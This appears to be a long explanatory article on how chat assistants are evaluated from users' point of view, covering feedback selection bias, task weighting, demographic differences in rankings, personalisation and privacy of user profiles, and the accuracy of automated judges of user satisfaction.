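### People who never click

Few users click feedback buttons, and those who do may differ from the rest. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely to have clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had already used AI tools were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak. Of 78 people who had given no feedback, 34.6% said they hadn't known they could.

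The survey can't show how common feedback is, because the researchers sought out people who had given it. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and most were men. The survey does suggest that clicks overrepresent frequent users, since someone who tries a chatbot twice, finds it confusing and never returns has little opportunity to click.

Users' satisfaction also affects whether they rate a conversation. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes the absent ratings as "missing not at random", because whether a conversation gets a rating depends on the quality researchers want to measure. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users click like and 10% of the dissatisfied users click dislike, there will be 8 likes and 20 dislikes, so only 29% of the clicks will be positive even though 80%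 of users are satisfied.

No one could detect this mistake from the clicks alone. If only 286 users were satisfied and 2.8% of each group clicked, there would also be 8 likes and 20 dislikes. More clicks of the same kind would not help, because both explanations predict the same proportions.

Morandi and Viswanathan simulated this problem with a public set of replies, treating GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The raw share of positive feedback was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. They then grouped conversations by topic, weighted each topic by how often it came up, and added rough figures for how often users leave likes and how far dislikes outnumber them. This reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. Grouping and weighting without those figures left an error of 22 to 33 points.

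Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can read both figures from its own records. But in the example of the 1,000 users, the records are the same in both cases, so the company would need outside evidence about who clicks. It could ask a random sample of users, including those who had never clicked, whether they were satisfied.

UXBench avoids part of this problem because it doesn't estimate what share of users are satisfied. Selection can still distort its list of failures. If users click when an answer is wordy but switch to another app without clicking when it is vague, verbosity will look more common than it is.

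UXBench Pro records how often each user gives feedback. It classes users as silent if they reacted to fewer than 1% of their prompts in the previous 30 days, and as light if they reacted only occasionally. Together, these groups make up 65.6% of its users. But the benchmark includes only conversations that contain explicit negative feedback, so even the "silent" users gave such feedback at least once, and people who never do are missing.

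## How experience varies with the task

Whether a reply is good depends on what the user wants from it. Someone looking up a pharmacy's opening hours may stop reading once they have them. A programmer with a crashing script won't mind reading a page of explanation if the fix works, but a friendly tone won't make up for a fix that fails. For a person deciding whether to leave a job, a good reply might start by asking about their savings, and there may be no correct answer to check it against. Unlike the programmer, someone who is lonely may want the conversation to last.

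A benchmark that covers more than one kind of task needs a list of task types and a weight for each, which sets how much that type counts towards the overall score. Both choices can change which model ranks first.

### Seven reasons to use a model

Wang and colleagues surveyed 411 people about these differences. They began with a list of purposes that other researchers had drawn from logs of Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and revised it after reading 50 ChatGPT conversations. The final list had seven "intents": finding information, solving problems in specialised fields, getting help with text, asking for advice, seeking creative ideas, leisure, and using a model through an API, which lets software send it requests directly.

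The kind of answer people wanted depended on their intent. For leisure, fewer than 40% preferred detailed replies to concise ones. Specialised problems and API use were the only intents for which more than half wanted professional knowledge rather than common sense. Some 56% thought personalisation would help with advice, compared with 22% for specialised problems, where mathematical and programming tools were more popular.

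Satisfaction also varied by intent and was highest for help with text, with over 80% of users satisfied or very satisfied. Users seeking creative ideas were the most often dissatisfied, at about 9% in the Chinese version of the survey and 18% in the English version. Satisfaction with help on specialised problems was the second highest in the English version but only about 58% in the Chinese one. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a cultural difference, though the two groups may also have used different models or brought different problems.

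Advice and leisure are harder to rank. Excluding API use, Chinese respondents rated the most and least common uses highest and those in between lower. This pattern suggests that advice, which about 40% of people had asked for, was among the weaker uses, and that leisure, which was less common, did somewhat better. But people rated only the uses they had tried, and those who used a chatbot for leisure were probably the ones who expected to enjoy it.

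### User Reported Scenarios

The same team, with one new member, then built a benchmark from people's own conversations. For *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) asked participants for five to ten recent conversations each, labelled with what the person had wanted. After removing duplicates and poor entries, they had 1,846 use cases from 712 people in 23 countries. About four in five use cases came from ChatGPT. The collection, named User Reported Scenarios (URS), covers six intents after the team dropped API use.

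They tested ten models on 1,024 of the cases. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their individual scores are history, but the averages show which tasks came out worst:

| Intent | A user's example | Use cases | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with text | Rephrase a report on a basketball final | 124 | 7.5 |
| Specialised problems | Work out how long a file transfer will take | 528 | 7.3 |
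| Factual questions | Explain what bitcoin is | 573 | 7.2 |
| Advice | Say how long vegan blueberry croissants keep | 269 | 6.9 |
| Creative ideas | Suggest an English name for a cat | 193 | 6.8 |
| Leisure | Recommend Cantonese songs that are easy to cover | 159 | 6.5 |

GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scored the answers. For each question, it received the user's intent, five criteria for that intent, and a reference answer that GPT-4 had also written, which counted as an 8. It compared the new answer with the reference, scored it on each criterion, and then gave it a final score. Factuality and meeting the user's needs are criteria for every intent, while the other three vary. For factual questions they are clarity, completeness and logical coherence, and for leisure they are engagement, appropriateness and creativity.

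These criteria make more sense than a single standard, but which ones apply depends on how the user labels the request. The person who asked about croissants labelled the question a request for advice, although it has a factual answer. The criteria for advice include creativity and richness but not clarity, so a plain answer such as "two days in an airtight tin" might lose marks even though it is exactly what the user wanted.

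URS also uses only the opening question of each conversation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may get a low score for asking the user for more detail, even if it would have met the user's need a turn later. This probably affects scores for advice the most.

The list of intents has no obvious place for companionship, since leisure mostly means films, music and games. Participants could write in other intents, and nobody added a valid one, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the list is fairly complete. But participants knew that researchers might publish their conversations, so anyone who had talked to a chatbot about something private, such as a divorce, had good reason to submit a less personal conversation instead.

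### What the correlation of 0.95 shows

Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between benchmark scores and users' satisfaction. They averaged the benchmark scores for each of six intents and compared them with the average satisfaction that 420 participants reported for that intent on a five-point scale, so the correlation is based on six data points. Advice, creative ideas and leisure had lower averages than the other three intents on both measures.

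The correlation is based on only six points, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.60 to 0.99. Much of the correlation could also come from the gap between the two groups of intents. If users had been equally satisfied with text, problems and facts, and less but equally satisfied with advice, creative ideas and leisure, the correlation with the averages in the table would still be 0.89. The result is reasonable evidence that the two groups differed, but weak evidence about the order within each group.

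The scores for different intents are also not quite comparable, because GPT-4's reference answer counted as an 8 regardless of its quality. A low average for leisure therefore means that most models fell further short of GPT-4 on leisure than on other intents, and users might still have enjoyed the answers.

Data from ChatGPT show a different pattern. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* summarises figures from a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in which software classified ChatGPT interactions as good or bad. Good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than 7 to 1 when people were expressing themselves, but by only 2.7 to 1 for technical help and 1.7 to 1 for images and other media. These ratios are rough, because people barely agreed when they labelled interaction quality for the study. The ratios may also reflect how easily people notice failure, since a programmer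 can run the code and report an error, while someone describing a bad day seldom has anything to correct.

Even if the 0.95 correlation were exact, it couldn't show which model users prefer, because averaging across models removes the differences between them. Swapping the names of the best and worst models in the results would change neither the averages nor the correlation.

Wang and colleagues tested the ranking of models separately. Five people compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and could not judge 50 of the pairs. Bradley-Terry scores from the other 350 had a correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark scores. Because this correlation is across the ten models, it is the more useful figure for choosing between them.

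However, each model took part in only about 70 of these comparisons. That is enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to separate models with similar scores, such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Alibaba's Qwen-max, which scored 7.50 and 7.48 overall. Only about 28 comparisons would have concerned leisure, far too few to check a ranking of ten models for that intent. The five judges were also not the people who had asked the questions.

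### Other lists of tasks

UXBench Pro, by Hong and colleagues, has a longer list. Its 1,000 test cases fall into twelve scenarios, with 29.1% of cases from work and 70.9% from the rest of life:

| Work | Cases | Life | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 110 | Emotional interaction | 125 |
| Office writing | 107 | Study help | 104 |
| Professional lookup (such as law or medicine) | 39 | General information | 104 |
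| Translation | 18 | Everyday services | 98 |
| Coding | 17 | Entertainment | 98 |
| | | Personal finance | 95 |
| | | Health and wellness | 85 |

The largest scenario in UXBench Pro is emotional interaction, which covers companionship and small talk, so the benchmark tests models as companions, as HALIE's social dialogue task did. The number of cases in each scenario doesn't reliably show what people do most, because Hong and colleagues capped the common scenarios and kept every case from the rare ones so that no single scenario would dominate. All the cases also come from conversations with negative feedback, so there were fewer cases from scenarios in which the assistant seldom annoyed users.

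Seventeen cases are too few to say much about how pleasant a model is to code with. But Hong and colleagues found that the effect of personalising replies varied far more between types of user than between work and life, so a finer list of tasks may not be the most urgent improvement.

The subject of a conversation is related to the user's purpose. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where people compare models. An analysis of more than 175,000 of its conversations found four main purposes: learning, seeking advice, generating content and retrieving information. People mostly asked about health to get advice and about science to learn. Adding more health cases to a benchmark would therefore also give more weight to requests for advice.

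A benchmark can instead focus on one kind of work. In *Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), university students spent 20 minutes with a model on an open-ended research task. The tasks covered eight disciplines, and some involved reviewing the literature while others involved proposing new ideas. The students then rated the model from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including how much time it had saved them and how well it adapted to their feedback.

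In 540 evaluations of four models, xAI's Grok 3 ranked first overall and in seven of the disciplines, but third in finance. Google's Gemini 2.5 ranked first in finance and last in education. This suggests that even "research" may be too broad a category to guide the choice of a model. However, each model had only about 17 evaluations per discipline, so some of these differences in ranking are probably due to chance.

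### What people use assistants for

The most detailed public figures cover ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. OpenAI has since published data based on a million messages a month up to September 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, now makes up 28.1% of messages. Writing accounts for 21.4%, images and other media for 8.8%, and technical help for 4.6%. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Data* that about one message in five seeks information. Work-related messages make up 32.2% of the total.

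That is close to UXBench Pro's 29.1%, but largely by coincidence, because UXBench Pro's share depends on where its authors set the cap. URS looks less like ordinary use. Help with text makes up 7% of its cases, yet writing accounted for 34.1% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024, a few months after the URS participants submitted their conversations. The categories don't match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. Perhaps people found it easier to copy a short question into a questionnaire than a long draft.

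Claims about how much people use chatbots for companionship vary even more. A *Harvard Business Review* article named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. David Deming, one of the economists behind the 2025 study, points out in *chatgpt really does offer mundane* that the article relied on online forums such as Reddit. Among ChatGPT messages, self-expression was far less common than writing and guidance. People may be more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a bereavement than about one that shortened an email.

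OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) on ChatGPT use leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use. Technical help fell from 13.5% of messages in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026, but some programmers may have moved to tools like Codex. A 4.6% weight for technical help would probably be too low in a benchmark for an office assistant.

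The weight given to each task also depends on whether researchers count conversations or people. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of US adults between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, but 49% of people had at least one conversation in which it was a main or secondary subject. Health would therefore get much more weight in a benchmark based on how many people ever need a task than in one based on the number of conversations.

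Uses can similarly rank differently in surveys that count people than in logs that count messages. *ChatGPT is the most popular AI tool for people in the US* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey in which most users turned to AI for help with searches. Seeking information, however, makes up only about a fifth of ChatGPT's messages.

### How weights change a ranking

Suppose users rate two invented models out of 5 for debugging and advice. Model A scores 4.6 for debugging and 3.6 for advice, while model B scores 4.0 for both. If debugging has a weight of w, a model's overall score is

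w × debugging score + (1 − w) × advice score

| | Debugging 60%, advice 40% | Debugging 20%, advice 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Model B | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Model A scores higher overall with the first set of weights and model B with the second, although the models and their user ratings are the same in both cases. The two models tie when debugging has a weight of 40%. A software company and an advice service could therefore each be right to choose a different model.

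Changing the weight of each intent can reverse the ranking of two models only if each model beats the other on at least one intent. In URS, GPT-4o beat Qwen-max on every intent except help with text. If the other five intents had equal weights, help with text would need about two-thirds of the total weight before Qwen-max scored higher overall.

Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-max had much closer scores, and their order depends on how the intents are weighted. The published overall scores weight each intent by its number of test questions, so specialised problems count for about 39% and text for 8%. Weighting all six intents equally puts Qwen-max ahead, by 7.40 to 7.38, because it was especially good at text. GLM-4 and ERNIE-Bot-4, two other Chinese models, also swap places, while the other six models keep their ranks.

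The mix of languages also weights the overall score. Qwen-max beat Claude 3 Opus on all six intents in English, but Claude led on four of the six in Chinese. Claude's narrow overall lead therefore depended on the Chinese questions, and no choice of task weights could have put it ahead in an English-only test.

Changing the weight of each topic often has little effect on a benchmark's ranking. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight models on how well they build interactive data dashboards. When its developers gave every topic equal weight, only two models swapped places, and their margins of error already overlapped. But dashboards are a narrow field, and reweighting is more likely to change the ranking when a benchmark includes both coding and companionship.

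A task's share of messages, an obvious choice of weight, reflects how good models already are at that task. If people rarely ask a chatbot for creative ideas because its ideas are poor, weighting by use will make that weakness look unimportant. Weighting by use also treats every message as equally important, although one question about mixing two medicines may matter more to someone than twenty about films.

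Ranking models separately for each task avoids some of these problems. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found that rankings within a single language and task type separated models more clearly than rankings from random groups of comparisons, with more predicted win rates close to 0% or 100%. People who want the same thing in the same language may agree more about which model is better. If a developer publishes a score for each task, a programmer can ignore the score for companionship, but each score is based on fewer ratings.

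## Differences between users

An average score can reasonably describe what a model is like to use if most people react similarly to its replies, but it may describe very few users' experience if their reactions differ.

Two people comparing the same pair of replies may disagree in several ways. They may choose different replies. They may lean toward the same reply, but one declares it the winner and the other declares a tie. Or they may agree that one reply is more accurate and the other friendlier, but disagree about which quality matters more. Disagreement about ties is less of a problem for an average across users than disagreement about the winner, because someone who declares a tie might be happy with either model.

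*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test models, found that much of the disagreement between users on ordinary prompts is about ties. Two people gave the same overall verdict 94% of the time on these prompts, but only 40% of the time on a small set of personalised prompts.

### Age, ethnicity and politics

HUMAINE, which recruits participants by demographic group, is the main source on how groups differ. Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank among the 28 models. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Many models were too close to tell apart, so chance would move some ranks. But chance affects all three comparisons and doesn't easily explain why the difference for age was about twice as large as the other two.

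Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in this older group in both countries.

Older people also chose an overall tie more often, in 12.5% of comparisons against 9.7% for the youngest group. Ties on task performance rose with age from 32% to 39%, but ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people may have different ideas of what AI should accomplish. But participants chose their own topics, so older people may just have asked more questions that both models answered equally well.

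HUMAINE's scoring assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up, so that being over 55 shifts a Democrat's preferences and a Republican's by the same amount. The researchers checked this assumption on tie rates. It worked well for age and politics in the US, where combinations accounted for only 7% of the variation between groups. For politics and ethnicity in the UK, combinations accounted for 50%, though some of those groups were tiny (Black supporters of Reform UK contributed only 26 comparisons).

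### How a slight tilt reorders a ranking

In June 2026, Prolific reported that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how much people write in optional comments. Prolific described this, a little loosely, as 1% of how individuals judge. Demographics were also only very weakly linked to the way people reach a verdict, at about 0.05 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

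This is compatible with the shifts in rank, because a small preference shared by many people can move a model many places in the ranking when its rivals are close. Suppose nine models win between 46% and 54% of their contests, one percentage point apart, with model E in the middle. Older people like model E slightly more than younger people do. The two groups are equally large and, for simplicity, judge the other eight models alike.

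| | Everyone | Older people | Younger people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests model E wins | 50% | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Model E's rank out of nine | 5th | 2nd | 8th |

Model E ranks six places higher with older people than with younger ones, but guessing each person's vote on it from their age would be right 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Age explains about 0.5% of the variation in these votes (0.035² / 0.25, where 0.25 is the variance of an evenly split vote).

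Prolific finds similar differences between countries. On its board of 51 models, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's flagship Qwen model rank three to four places higher in the US than in the UK. The reverse is true of Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models. A company with a large British audience could use these differences, but they would be a poor reason to recommend a model to one British person.

### Styles of judgement

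Prolific found larger and more persistent differences in how people combine their opinions on separate qualities into an overall vote. It calls a vote a "sweep" if the winner led on nearly every quality (42% of votes), a "focus" vote if the winner led on some and tied on the rest (41%), and a "flip" if the loser led on at least one (17%). Flips show most clearly how someone weighs one quality against another, as when they trust one model more but vote for the livelier one.

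People tend to repeat their voting patterns. Among 9,681 people who made at least two comparisons, the same pattern recurred 2.7 times as often as chance would predict, even with different models and topics. This figure probably refers to the 15 or so finer patterns that Prolific also identified, because sweeps, in which a participant picks the same model for all five questions, are so common that they could recur at most 2.4 times as often as chance. A pattern that makes up 7% of all votes would then recur about 19% of the time, so most of a person's votes would still follow other patterns. Some of the repetition may also reflect a lack of effort, since a participant in a hurry could sweep every time just by clicking the same model for each question.

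A person's past votes help predict whether they will declare a tie. Using those votes raised prediction accuracy from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving software a person's past reasoning improved its prediction of the winner by only about one percentage point. Prolific concludes that people who pick a winner largely agree on which reply is better, and that people differ mainly in whether they pick one.

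The conclusion about ties is well supported, but the one about agreement is less certain. Prolific's software predicted only about 66% of winners, and personal taste could account for some of the rest. People may also be inconsistent, but Prolific says it would need the same people to repeat the same comparisons to find out.

In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same reply in 68% of them. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If people in general are this inconsistent, much of the apparent disagreement between users would occur even if they all had the same tastes.

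### Profiles and personalised replies

If users differ, a model might serve them better by adapting its replies to each of them. UXBench Pro tests this with a seven-part profile of the user behind each of its 1,000 requests. Hong and colleagues derived the profiles from activity on the assistant's platform and from data about users' devices:

| Part of the profile | Categories | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
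| Feedback habits | Silent, light, critical, lenient, expressive | Reactions to replies over 30 days |
| Age | Four age bands | Age recorded by the platform |
| Spending power | Low, medium, high, flagship | Price of the user's phone |
| Use of AI | Light, regular, heavy | Number of prompts, rival AI apps on the phone |
| Role | Student, working-age, parent, retired | Age, student status, parenting status |
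| Region | Metropolis, town, rural | City of residence |
| Schooling | Low, middle, higher | Education data from the platform |

Critical users mostly react negatively and lenient users mostly positively, while expressive users often react both ways. Software turns a user's profile into a short description, such as a well-educated adult in a major city who uses AI often and tends to be critical.

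Seven assistants answered the requests with and without this description, and a reward model chose between the two replies. Hong and colleagues had trained the reward model on pairs in which a user had asked for a new version of a reply, assuming that the later version was better. The users never saw these assistants' replies, so the results are predictions of their preferences.

The reward model chose the personalised reply in 45.2% of comparisons overall. When users were grouped by feedback habit, the rate was 62.8% for expressive users, 61.3% for critical, 43.9% for lenient, 39.5% for silent and 38.1% for light users. Hong and colleagues report a spread of 24.8 percentage points between the highest and lowest of these groups, compared with 4.0 points between work and life tasks. That comparison is somewhat uneven, because five groups have more room to differ than two. Across UXBench Pro's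 twelve task scenarios, the rate ranged from 38.8% for professional lookup to 50.2% for entertainment. This spread of 11 points is larger than the gap between work and life tasks, but less than half the spread between feedback habits.

Silent and light users make up nearly two-thirds of the sample, so they lower the average. With equal weight for all five groups, personalised and ordinary replies score about the same. The benchmark could therefore show personalisation as harmful or harmless depending on how it weights users.

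### What the evaluator knows

The reward model's choices also depended on whether it was given the profile. It chose the ordinary reply in 62.5% of comparisons without the profile and 54.8% with it, although the replies were the same.

A personalised reply can look worse to a judge who doesn't know who it is for. If a teenager asks what inflation is, a good reply might use pocket money as an example. A judge who doesn't know the user's age might find this childish and prefer a textbook definition.

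However, the reward model might have become more favourable simply because it had been given a profile, whatever it contained. To test this, Hong and colleagues replaced each true profile with a scrambled one, which removed 57% of the shift, or about 4.4 of the 7.7 percentage points. They conclude that the shift came from the match between user and profile, but 3.3 points remained with the scrambled profiles, so the match accounts for only part of it. Scrambling removed 66% of the shift for expressive users but only 34% for silent ones, about whom the platform had less feedback.

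Automated judges that see a user's profile can overrate replies that use personal information, so access to the profile does not guarantee a better verdict. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that automated judges with access to users' memories chose personalised replies substantially more often than the users did.

That study also collected judgements from the users themselves. Participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to compile a profile and a list of recent questions, then added events from the past month. One of three models answered each question twice, once with relevant memories and once without. After removing low-quality responses, the researchers had 821 judgements from 87 people.

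When the model used memories where relevant, people preferred the personalised reply in 38.7% of comparisons and the unpersonalised one in 41.9%, and rated the two about the same in the rest. Telling the model to use personal information whenever possible lowered the personalised reply's share to 34.6%, against 49.3% for the other. Telling it to use personal information only when that would meaningfully improve the answer raised the share to 43.3%, slightly ahead of the other reply's 40.6%. The researchers had selected the questions for which memory changed the answer most, so these figures don't show how often personalisation matters in ordinary use.

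The benefit of personalisation also depends on the model. In UXBench Pro, GPT-5.5 was the only assistant whose personalised replies beat its ordinary ones for all five types of user, and the only one that did not systematically shorten its replies when given a profile. Personalised replies tended to win less often the more an assistant shortened them. This is surprising because verbosity is a leading complaint in the benchmark. The assistants may have cut useful content along with the padding, or the reward model may favour longer replies.

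Profiles helped most at the start of a conversation, when the personalised reply won about half the time. After four or more turns, it won 39.6% of the time. By then the user has usually revealed what they want, and an assistant that still relies on a general profile may get it wrong.

### Predicting one person's ratings

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersTurnBench, a benchmark for predicting how a particular user would rate a particular reply. It draws on Chinese conversations about planning meals, gifts and trips, and learning a new skill. Participants rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the main test covers 90 participants and 6,474 replies.

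To predict a person's ratings for travel planning, for example, a language model first reads that person's rated conversations from the other three kinds of task. It compares replies that scored 3 with those that scored 4, and 4s with 5s, to infer what the person requires for each score. It also notes their preferred format and any unusual demands. The model then uses these notes to rate the travel replies.

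A last step corrects for how generously the person rates. The software ranks its predictions for that person and converts them into scores in the same proportions as the person's past ratings. If the person gave half of the earlier replies a 5, the top half of the predictions become 5s.

The predictions had a correlation of 0.36 with the real ratings, compared with 0.21 for the best judge that knew nothing about the user. They were also better at finding replies rated 3 or below, with the score for this task rising from 0.30 to 0.37 out of 1. That score combines the share of these replies that the software finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

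Even with these improvements, a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings. Copying the score that the same person gave to the most similar earlier reply achieved 0.33. Much of the gain may therefore come from knowing how generously each person rates rather than what they like.

This would also explain why personal history helped here but hardly improved Prolific's prediction of winners. A generous person may rate two replies 5 and 4, and a strict person may rate them 3 and 2, but both prefer the same reply.

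PersTurnBench uses the same method to compare models. Each model writes the next reply at 300 points in the recorded conversations, and the software predicts the user's rating. Of the seven models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the highest average, 4.81, and MiniMax M2.7 the lowest, 4.43. Averaging over users reduces random errors but not errors that are the same for all users. For example, if the software overrates detailed plans for everyone, a model that writes them will score too high. Wang and colleagues recommend the benchmark for screening models before a study with real users, not as a replacement for one.

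### Languages and countries

HUMAINE covers only the US and the UK, UXBench Pro covers one Chinese assistant, and PersTurnBench's participants were mostly students. If rankings differ by several places between two countries that share a language, they may differ more between countries that don't.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* analysed about 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages. xAI's Grok 4 ranked among the top five of 52 models overall but last in the Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. A ranking for one language family is based on far fewer votes than the overall ranking, so its exact order is uncertain.

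A reliable difference in rankings between languages may reflect how well the models write in each language rather than what the speakers want. For example, English and Arabic speakers with the same tastes could rank a model differently if it writes excellent English but clumsy Arabic. Bilingual users could help to separate these explanations by judging the same models in both languages.

### The privacy cost of profiles

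UXBench Pro uses personal information to sort users into types. The spending category starts with the price of a user's phone, and signs that the user owns a home, belongs to a luxury-housing group or works at a prominent company can raise it to the top level. Someone who asked an assistant about a headache may not expect the question to be linked to their property or employer.

Hong and colleagues took several precautions to protect users' privacy. The users had opted in, the published profiles contain only broad categories, and software running on the researchers' own systems rewrote each request to remove identifying details. But broad categories can still identify people in combination. The seven parts of a profile allow up to 8,640 combinations, not counting unknown values, and there are only 1,000 test cases. Many combinations are impossible or rare, but some users could be the only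 ones with their profile, and an acquaintance might recognise them from it.

Researchers can reduce the privacy risk by collecting less personal data. In Hong and colleagues' tests, changing the user's region had essentially no effect on the reward model's accuracy, so there is good reason not to collect the user's city. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants could edit their profiles before sharing them, and their full conversation histories never went to the researchers' servers.

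### One average, several rankings or a personal prediction

A single average makes the most of limited data and is the natural choice for a school or company that has to pick one model for everyone. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when people's preferences differ, a Bradley-Terry ranking is in effect a Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an option for beating as many others as possible. The majority's favourite therefore does not always rank first.

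Suppose 55% of users prefer a brief model to a moderate one, and a moderate one to a wordy one. The other 45% like the moderate model best and the brief one least. The brief model gets 55% of the vote against each rival. The moderate model gets 45% against the brief one and 100% against the wordy one, so it ranks first by average vote share, with 72.5%. The moderate model may be a good choice for a shared product, since nobody likes it least, but it is the wrong recommendation for most people choosing a model for themselves, because they prefer the brief one.

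An average can also hide the preferences of a large minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which 60% of users rank six models from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. The usual method puts a, b and c on top, so a user who tries only those three has a 40% chance of disliking them all. A different population could produce exactly the same vote totals with everyone's favourite in the top three, and the method would give both populations the same ranking.

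One proposal is a single ranking that represents such minorities. For any k, no more than about one in k users should prefer any one model outside the top k to every model in it. In the example, 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c, so f has to move into the top three. Finding such a ranking requires several votes from each user, because single votes from different users can't show which preferences the same person holds.

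Separate rankings are more useful when people can easily tell which one applies to them, as with rankings by language. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* reports that five rankings could cover over 96% of Arena's votes, compared with 21% for one overall ranking. This comparison favors the five rankings because a vote counts as covered if any of them predicts it well enough. Two opposite rankings with large gaps between models could cover nearly every vote, even if people had voted at random. Rankings by age or politics are harder to justify as personal advice because those traits reveal little about an individual. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) offers an alternative in which users choose and weight the kinds of prompts that matter to them and see how the ranking changes.

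Personal predictions are most justified when someone's tastes are unusual and the software has enough evidence of them. A few dozen votes are not enough. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 frequent users of Chatbot Arena. Their average correlation with the overall Bradley-Terry ranking was only 0.04, which the paper treats as strong evidence that averages fail most users. But the users asked about 59 questions each, spread over 20 models, so each model took part in only about six of a typical user's contests. With six contests each, there is about a one-in-three chance that a model that tends to win 60% of the time would do no better than one that tends to win 40%. With Elo ratings, which change only gradually with each vote, the correlation on the same votes was 0.43.

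Predictions can also be made without a user's history. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that can judge replies by different criteria and used it to rank models. A person who wants short answers could then say so, without sharing their past conversations or the price of their phone.

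## Automated judges of experience

People can't judge every reply in most benchmarks, especially when new models appear every few weeks. Many benchmarks instead use software, nearly always another language model, to predict from a conversation whether the user was satisfied.

### Instructed judges and trained judges

The quickest way to make an automated judge is to give an ordinary language model a conversation, some criteria and a format for its verdict, such as a score out of 10. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early study in which strong judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. However, the order of two replies can change which one a judge picks, and judges tend to favour their own writing, perhaps partly because it is familiar.

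A reward model learns from examples instead. Its developers train a language model on replies whose reception they know, such as ones users liked or disliked. The training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the model more likely to predict the verdict the user gave. Companies also use reward models to train assistants to write replies that score highly.

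### Missed disappointments

In the first part of UXBench, Hong and colleagues had 26 models predict whether users were satisfied with 2,000 replies, half of which had drawn negative feedback. The table shows four of these models and the reward model the researchers trained later.

| Judge | Correct overall | Good experiences recognised | Bad experiences recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
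| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4% | 91.6% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Trained reward model | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate untrained judge, but it missed more than a third of the bad experiences. DeepSeek V3 missed nearly all of them. All 26 models were biased towards positive verdicts, so their verdicts would overstate user satisfaction. If half the users were satisfied, Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts would put satisfaction at about 64% and DeepSeek V3's at about 94%.

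Hong and colleagues suggest that models are used to spotting factual errors, whereas these users were mostly unhappy about things like verbosity and tone. Alternatively, the models may rate replies as good by default because most replies are good. In ordinary use, that default would prevent many false alarms. If 100 out of 1,000 users were disappointed, Claude Opus 4.7 would flag about 62 of them, but also about 98 satisfied users. DeepSeek V3 would flag only about 12 of the disappointed users, but just 3 satisfied ones. A company that wants to find as many failures as possible needs a judge like Claude Opus 4.7, while one that wants to act on every warning might prefer a judge like DeepSeek V3.

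The three customer-service professionals who judged samples of these cases were no more accurate overall than the best models, but they recognised 72% to 76% of the bad experiences. Although each saw only 25 bad experiences, their results suggest that the transcripts contained signs of dissatisfaction that most models missed.

### Yes or no, scales and rubrics

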